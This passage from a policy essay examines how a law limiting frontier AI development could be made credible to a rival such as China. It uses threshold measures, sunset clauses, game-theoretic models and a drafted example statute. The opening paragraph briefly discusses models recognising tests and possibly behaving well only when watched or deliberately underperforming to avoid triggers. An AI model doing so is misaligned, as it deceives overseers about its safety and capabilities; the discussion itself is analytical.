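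Models may also recognize that they are being tested. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in a behavioral evaluation. This does not prove that the model acted differently, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would look safer than it was, and one that deliberately did badly in a test of ability could keep a trigger from firing. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model would find it harder to disguise the speed of a company's research, which is an advantage of the thresholds for AI-accelerated progress, although the evidence of that speed is mostly secret.

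### A shared limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that every developer could use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, called pretraining. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model gives the actual next word (strictly, the next token) the probability pᵢ at each of N places in a text, then

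loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. At a probability of 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4, and lower numbers mean better predictions. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity would reflect gains from a better training method that needed less computing.

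OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, proposes a policy based on such measures. Developers would agree on "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability. Development would stop at each limit by default until developers showed that they had sufficient safeguards, which is stricter than Google's present rules. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism would be fair only if each company, rather than someone independent, judged its safeguards.

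Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though o3 was more capable.

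Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

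Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they have the same problems as the existing policies. A model may recognize when it is being tested for the first two, and the best evidence about the third is in company records that competitors would like to see.

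## What a foreign rival could rely on

A foreign government deciding whether to hold back its own AI program must guess what another country's law will still require several years from now. An AI company has an easier task, because it can at least test a competitor's released models. The table compares the earlier cases on the points that would matter most to such a government.

| Case | If nobody acts | Who judges the condition | Automatic or only permitted | How violations come to light | Result |
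|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ban of 1810 | Trade stays open | The President | Automatic after a proclamation | Merchants and consuls | A letter was enough to revive the ban on Britain |
| Surveillance powers | The powers lapse | Nobody (fixed date) | Automatic | Courts and Congress, mostly in secret | Lapses in 2015, 2020 and 2026 |
| Export controls before 2018 | The act lapses | Nobody (fixed date) | Automatic | License records and investigations | Presidents continued the controls by emergency order |
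| Anti-satellite test bans | The ban lapses after about a year | The President | Tests permitted after a Soviet test | Tracking of launches and orbits | No certified Soviet test; the last ban expired in 1988 |
| Nuclear test ban | The ban stays | Nobody named | Tests permitted after a foreign test | Earthquake sensors | The ban ended in 1998, but the United States did not test |
| Budget cuts | Spending falls | The White House budget office, from 1987 | Automatic | Published accounts | Congress reduced or replaced most of the cuts |
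| Doctors' fees | Fees fall | Nobody (formula) | Automatic | Published accounts | Congress overrode the formula 17 times, then repealed it |
| Ozone treaty | The limits stay | The members, after expert review | Members may vote for a change | National reports and measurements of the air | Members tightened the limits |
| Australian cloning laws | The bans stay | Parliament, after expert review | Parliament may vote for a change | Licensing | Parliament allowed some cloning for research |
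| EU compute threshold | The threshold stays | The European Commission | Change when the Commission finds it necessary | Company records | No change by July 2026 |
| AI company policies | The policy stays | The company | Some safeguards required, most pauses optional | Mostly the company's own tests | Some pauses, and several rewritten triggers |

Only the anti-satellite and nuclear test bans restrained a weapon that a rival also had, and both merely permitted the Americans to respond if a rival tested. The budget and doctors' fee laws required a painful response without any further decision, and Congress kept softening or blocking it. A rival thinking of cheating would therefore want to know whether anyone would notice and then act. A rival willing to hold back would worry instead that the law might end for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, as the nuclear ban did when India tested.

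### A model of the rival's choice

Suppose a country has outlawed its own most advanced AI development, and one rival decides each year whether to hold back too. In arbitrary units, the rival gets R = 3 a year if both hold back, T = 5 if it races alone, and P = 1 if both race. It values a benefit next year at δ = 0.9 times the same benefit now. If the rival holds back, the law survives each year with probability s. Assume for the moment that the first country always notices cheating and ends its own restraint after one year, and that both race for good once the law is gone.

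It is simplest to count only what the rival gains beyond the 1 it would get from racing anyway. If it holds back, it gains R − P = 2 this year, the same next year if the law survives, and so on:

(R − P) × (1 + δs + (δs)² + …) = (R − P) / (1 − δs)

If it cheats, it gains T − P = 4 once and nothing afterward. Holding back pays if

(R − P) / (1 − δs) ≥ T − P, which rearranges to δs ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

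With these numbers the right-hand side is 2/4, so s must be at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. This minimum is surprisingly low, since a law that just meets it has only about a 5 percent chance of lasting five years. The rival accepts that risk because cheating would benefit it for only one year.

Economists have modelled broken promises as a matter of probability. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best plan it can and then breaks it with a constant probability. The risk that a legislature will repeal a law is less steady, because it can jump after an election.

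Now suppose the first country detects cheating with probability d each year. A rival that escapes detection keeps earning T as long as the law survives, so cheating is worth (T − P) / (1 − δs(1 − d)). With the same payoffs, holding back pays if

δs ≥ 1 / (1 + d)

At d = 0.5, s must be at least 0.74. If d is below about 0.11, even a law certain to last forever would not be enough. A violation that the first country sees but ignores does the rival no harm, so d is the chance that the country both sees the violation and responds to it.

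A rival that holds back may also give up something it cannot quickly recover, such as the research teams it disbands. Suppose it loses 4 whenever the law ends while it is still holding back. With certain detection, the condition becomes

(2 − 0.9 × 4 × (1 − s)) / (1 − 0.9s) ≥ 4

and s must reach 0.78. The danger of being left behind thus raises the bar about as much as missing half of all violations does.

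### What an expiry date does to the calculation

A five-year law that is completely secure until it expires gives the rival little reason to cheat at first and the most reason in the last year. Let q be the chance of renewal and V be how much more a new five-year term is worth to the rival than racing. In the last year, holding back is worth 2 + 0.9qV and cheating is worth 4, so the rival has reason to hold back only if qV is at least 2.22.

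At the break-even point, the last year and everything after it are together worth exactly 4. Working back from there gives V = 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.458 + (0.6561 × 4), or about 9.50. The chance of renewal therefore has to be at least 2.22/9.50, or about 0.23. A chance this low is enough because renewal adds five more years.

The same method works for other terms and for the less favorable assumptions:

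| Length of each term | Renewal chance needed, with certain detection and no loss | With detection half the time | With certain detection and a loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 3 years | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

An expiry date still makes a law less reliable. A five-year law with a 0.23 chance of renewal is as likely to reach its sixth year as an open-ended law with about a 0.75 chance of surviving each year, but the open-ended law needs only a 0.56 chance each year to keep the rival holding back. The five-year law concentrates all the risk at a date the rival knows in advance. If renewal were impossible, the rival would do best to hold back for four years and race in the fifth.

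These results depend heavily on the prize for racing alone. If T were 20 instead of 5, the open-ended law would need a 0.99 probability of surviving each year, and if T were above 21, no law would be enough. People who think the first country to build very advanced AI would gain a decisive lead believe the prize is roughly this large. At the other extreme, a rival that feared the technology enough to prefer joint restraint to racing alone would hold back without needing any such calculation.

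The required value of s also depends on how long the first country takes to respond to cheating. It is 0.56 if the response takes one year and 0.79 if it takes two. A longer delay is a concern with AI because a rival could gain much more from two years of racing than from two years of testing a slow anti-satellite weapon.

The model fails altogether if the rival expects to win the race and so prefers racing to joint restraint. It also assumes that the law stops the first country. If a secret military project continued, or if companies moved their training abroad, the rival would get very little in return for holding back.

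### Expire, adjust or stay

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues for expiry by default in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025). He and Dickinson write that a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof", because supporters of a rule must justify renewing it with evidence. Without one, they argue, companies build their businesses around the rule, a compliance industry forms to defend it, and inertia keeps it in place. Their example is a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric, which became in effect a national standard before people understood the harm to health from the flame-retardant chemicals.

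Some writers would pair an expiry date with a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until the government can enforce it. They doubt that legislators will write such laws, since voters reward visible action more than patient experiment. They would rather leave most AI harms to the courts. Courts may be suited to a defamation claim against a chatbot's maker, but leaving harms to them gives a foreign government no promise to rely on.

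In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier also admits that expiry dates have often disappointed. Legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review later, then make the law permanent after a poor one. Vague criteria for renewal leave companies unsure whether to comply fully with a law that may soon end. Frazier proposes setting the criteria in advance and having university researchers apply them.

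The past reviews that Frazier cites give some grounds for hope. Nine federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A 2014 study of hundreds of later reviews found that agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. But that figure includes clarifications, so it is a poor measure of how often reviewers found a serious mistake.

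Frazier's case is strongest for rules on audits and paperwork, because researchers can measure their costs and benefits while the rules are in force. It is weaker for restraints such as bans, because years without incident under a ban prove little. Frazier most values making supporters prove their case again on a known date, but a foreign rival would like that feature least, because the rival would have to prepare for the supporters to fail.

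*Adaptive AI Laws*, by Penn State law professor Martin Skladany, proposes that legislators write laws now that would adjust automatically to several possible futures. A trigger would start a rule at a set point, a sliding scale would tighten it gradually as models grew more powerful, and a "decision tree" would prescribe different rules depending on AI's effects. For example, the law would restrict children's access to AI if it harmed their education and provide more public money if it helped.

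Skladany extends this to bans. AI companies already use models to propose new biological agents, which human scientists then make in a laboratory. A law passed today could forbid companies from giving the laboratory work to robots once the models reached a stated level of capability. Legislators would not have to decide now whether that level was near, and companies would know in advance that reaching it would trigger the ban. Skladany thinks companies' own if-then promises are not enough, because they carry no penalties, do not apply to every developer and leave private firms to decide what is safe.

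A hard trigger would give a foreign rival a good deal to rely on if the triggering event were easy to observe. But Skladany's hard triggers depend on a "predetermined AI benchmark", and developers have been saturating benchmarks within months. The doctors' fee formula is a more worrying precedent, because it was exact and automatic and legislators still overrode it. Skladany is right that legislators could always amend an adaptive law, which he presents as an advantage, but that freedom also makes the stability he promises less certain.

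A third design makes the prohibition permanent and lets an agency change its technical details. The argument for it is that people may agree for decades that nobody should build a certain kind of system, while the number used to identify such a system goes out of date in a year. The ozone treaty's members kept one goal and changed their schedules repeatedly. Dickinson and Frazier would object that this is the sticky statute they warn against, and that it would be harmful if the prohibition turned out to be a mistake.

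Of these designs, a permanent ban gives a foreign rival the most to rely on, provided that someone updates it. But its advantage over a law with an expiry date shrinks as renewal becomes more likely. A rival could rely more on a five-year ban with broad support than on a permanent ban that passed by one vote and that the opposition had promised to repeal.

### Escape clauses and agreements of limited length

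Central banks face a similar choice between firmness and flexibility, and the same time-inconsistency problem. One solution is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation and let the government overrule that person, with a political penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the penalty is too high for overruling to be worthwhile. In an extreme crisis the government would accept it, so the banker gives way before being overruled. A way out that carries a penalty can therefore make a promise more flexible without making it worthless.

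Susanne Lohmann, who helped develop this idea, later argued in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) that the penalty for breaking a promise comes from an audience able to notice the breach and punish it. A man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him can later dispute what he said, but he can hardly do so after a wedding in front of their relatives. For a government, the audience is voters, investors and other governments, who can respond to a broken promise by voting against the government, moving their money or refusing to cooperate on something else.

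Audiences differ in what they can follow. Voters notice when a central banker is dismissed, since the news makes the front page, but few could say whether the bank had met a technical target. Specialists can follow the details and excuse a departure from the target when circumstances justify it. Lohmann therefore expects well-designed institutions to have several parts, each with its own audience.

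There is a good argument for separating an AI ban from its numerical thresholds. Voters and foreign governments could easily see that Congress had lifted the ban, whereas a yearly change to a compute threshold would interest mainly engineers, who could judge whether it was a correction or a loophole. A foreign test of a weapon is also a good condition for ending the ban because ordinary people can understand it. If the condition were a disputed score in a private evaluation, they could not tell whether it was a valid reason to end the ban or an excuse.

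Governments often make time-limited commitments to one another. In a random sample of international agreements described in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, most had a limited duration, including more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. This seems odd if governments make treaties to bind themselves.

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) uses a model to explain why parties make an agreement for a limited time and then renegotiate. In the model, they do not know at first how the agreement will divide the gains, and they learn by living under it. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, for example, set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African growers expected to expand, and a limited term let both sides sign.

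The more uncertain the parties are, the more a short term helps them. Koremenos adds that "noise", or changes in results unrelated to the agreement, makes a short term less useful because the parties learn less from experience. The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the kind of uncertainty Koremenos describes and gave it an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

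Later work supports the general argument. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested it on a random sample of agreements and found that limited terms become more common as uncertainty and governments' risk aversion increase. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that governments reopen investment treaties when they learn what their promises involve legally and politically.

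A restraint on AI would involve a lot of uncertainty and noise. Nobody knows which country would gain more from a pause, and that uncertainty favors a short term. But AI progress also depends on chips, money and new ideas, so the parties might learn little about the pause's effects even after five years.

When a treaty expires, both governments can trade concessions for its renewal, whereas a foreign rival has no part in another country's decision to renew a statute. Koremenos's evidence therefore supports a treaty of limited length better than it supports a domestic ban with an expiry date.

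### Chinese doubts, and China's own interim rules

China is the rival American legislators usually have in mind. Chinese commentary on the American debate about slowing AI suggests that Beijing might not see American restraint as restraint. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (September 2026) reported Chinese experts' view that both American camps, those who would slow AI and those who would not, wanted to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and attributed the story to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so this is poor evidence of what China's leaders privately think.

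The suspicion still has some basis. That month President Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Global Times). If both countries observed a limit while the United States kept its lead and its export controls, China might see the limit as a way to keep it behind. In the model, that would lower the value of joint restraint. If R were 2 for China instead of 3, the law would need a 0.83 probability of surviving each year.

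Friendly words seem unlikely to reassure China much. Hass of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, writes in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* (2026) that China remains wary despite Trump's conciliatory gestures. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the commentator Nikola Mikovic asked on a Chinese diplomacy website whether Trump had meant what he said (*Can China trust Trump?*, 2026). A statute that no president could end alone would answer some of these doubts about motives and presidents, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks Congress wants to contain China too.

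Others in China are more open to cooperation. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways even as they compete. During the May visit, the two presidents agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of catastrophic AI risks, has collected official Chinese statements about keeping AI under human control in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). If those statements are sincere, China may value joint restraint more than the suspicious commentary implies.

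In July 2023 Chinese regulators published "interim measures" on generative AI, which took effect that August. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) says the word "interim" suggests that the measures might change. Regulators had already loosened the April draft. For instance, the draft required companies to ensure that their systems' output was true, but the published version required them to take "effective measures" to make it more accurate.

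These measures have a start date but no expiry date, so they continue if nobody acts. They were still among China's AI regulations three years later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In April 2026 regulators added interim rules on AI services that offer human-like emotional interaction, in force from July 15 (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). Rules on ethics reviews are labelled "trial", according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a law firm's guide to the new rules (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

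Chinese officials can try a rule and replace it without waiting for the national legislature. This makes mistakes easy to correct but gives foreigners little to rely on, since officials could drop a restriction as quickly as they adopted it. The 2023 measures also exempt research that companies do not offer to the public in China, so they do not limit how powerful a model a Chinese laboratory may train. An American law that waited for China to pass a similar restraint would therefore have to look at what Chinese developers did as well as the text and title of the rules.

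### An AI restraint law, clause by clause

If Congress wanted to limit American AI development and give China a reason to do the same, it could combine a lasting ban with several devices from earlier cases. The wording and the figure of 10^28 operations are invented for illustration.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Lasting core | "No person or federal agency may use more than 10^28 operations to train an AI model." |
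| Yearly threshold update | "Each January the agency shall lower this limit as far as necessary to hold constant the ability that developers can reach under it. The agency may later reverse a reduction but may not exceed 10^28." |
| Named rivals | "Only a training run above the limit in China, or in a country that Congress adds by law, permits a certification." |
| Evidence standard | "Before certifying such a run, the President shall obtain written assessments from the intelligence agencies and a panel of outside experts, and shall explain any disagreement with them." |
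| Notice period | "The limit stays in force for at least 180 days after the President publishes the certification." |
| Vote | "During those 180 days each chamber shall vote on a bill to lift the limit. Unless the bill becomes law, the limit stays." |
| Savings clause | "If Congress repeals this act without a certification, the limit continues for 12 months, as do investigations of earlier violations." |

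The core ban has no expiry date, so a rival would not face the last year before expiry, which is dangerous in the model. It also covers federal agencies, because China would worry at least as much about a secret military AI model as about a commercial one. The loss of flexibility is severe if the ban turns out to be a mistake, since 41 senators could usually block its repeal. The history of the anti-satellite bans still supports leaving out an expiry date, because their supporters had to win again every year, and in 1988 the House refused to make the ban permanent.

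A compute threshold meant to cap AI ability has to fall as methods improve. This is unusual, because governments intend the compute thresholds in AI rules to rise over time, so that extra scrutiny falls on only a few of the most advanced systems (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a limit of 10^28 would have to drop to 5 × 10^27 after one year and 1.25 × 10^27 after three.

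A rival can rely on the limit to keep its meaning and never exceed the original number. American companies lose the benefit of their own more efficient methods, and some would have built data centers they could not fully use. The agency can undo a reduction that went too far, which the EPA largely could not do under the American ozone law. The EU's unchanged threshold is the best argument for requiring a yearly update. Compute is still a doubtful measure, and the agency would have to count every stage of training, or developers would move their work into any stage it left out.

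If the law named China, a reckless third country could not end the arrangement the way India did with the nuclear test ban. This would protect a compliant China from the conduct of others and so raise s. However, the United States would remain bound if a dangerous program appeared in a country Congress had not listed, at least until Congress amended the law. A Chinese company training a model in a third country would raise the same problem, so drafters might do better to cover developers under Chinese control wherever they work.

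Under a strict evidence standard, the President will make fewer false accusations, which helps the law survive, but more real violations will go unpunished. Suppose that under a strict standard the law's survival chance is 0.90 and the chance of detecting a violation is 0.5. In the model, deterring the rival then takes a survival chance of at least 0.74, so the rival holds back. Suppose a loose standard raises the detection chance to 0.8, but false alarms reduce the survival chance to 0.60. Deterrence now takes at least 0.62, so the rival cheats even though the United States has become better at catching it.

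Better evidence would ease the trade-off. Belfield suggests giving auditors of large data centers detailed usage reports and having inspectors check the chips for tampering. An international agency could monitor each country's system. Belfield warns that these measures would matter less if developers learn to train models with far less computing or to spread the work over many sites.

American law cannot make China admit inspectors. Yang (2025), writing for an advocacy group critical of the Chinese government, complained that under a trade truce American concessions were open and measurable while China's pledges were hard to monitor. An AI restraint could easily have the same defect. Congress might therefore delay the whole law until China accepted inspections, a sunrise clause of the kind Frazier recommends. That would make violations easier to detect, but it would also let China decide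 whether the law ever took effect.

Congress may leave the finding to the President but not to an official whom Congress can remove, so the expert panel can only advise. Madison's acceptance of Napoleon's letter shows why the President should be required to seek that advice. To protect intelligence sources, the President might publish only a summary of the panel's reasoning. That would weaken what Lohmann calls the audience, the people who can punish a broken commitment.

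Napoleon's letter is also an argument for the notice period, because Congress had set aside no time to check his claim. Under the invented law, China would have 180 days to answer an accusation, stop the offending work or prepare for a race. If the warning halved China's loss from 4 to 2, the survival chance China needed would fall from 0.78 to 0.70. But the United States would stay bound during those 180 days even if China really was cheating and moving ahead. At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that AI models can complete would roughly triple in that time.

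The vote prevents a president who dislikes the limit from ending it alone. It also lets Congress decide that a small or accidental violation does not justify a race, much as American leaders chose not to answer the foreign nuclear tests of the 1990s. But the power to forgive violations also makes it easier for a rival to get away with cheating. If the United States would detect 80 percent of violations and Congress would lift the limit in 60 percent of those cases, the effective detection chance is 0.48, and the law needs a 0.75 probability of surviving each year.

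Congress would need special rules that guaranteed a decision by simple majority, so that a minority could not block a justified response. The budget laws included a fast procedure of this kind. The Australian government's initial decision to shelve the Lockhart report shows why the law should require a vote, not just allow one. Either chamber could still change its own rules later, and a president could veto the bill.

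The savings clause covers repeal for domestic reasons, which a rival can't prevent or predict. A fixed 12 months would give China more certainty than the surveillance law did, because the extra time under that law depended on when a court had last approved the program. The drawback is that the law would stay in force for another year after Congress had decided to end it.

A later Congress could delete the savings clause in the same bill that repealed the ban. But it would have to vote openly to withdraw the promised warning, and China would learn of the plan while the bill was still before Congress.
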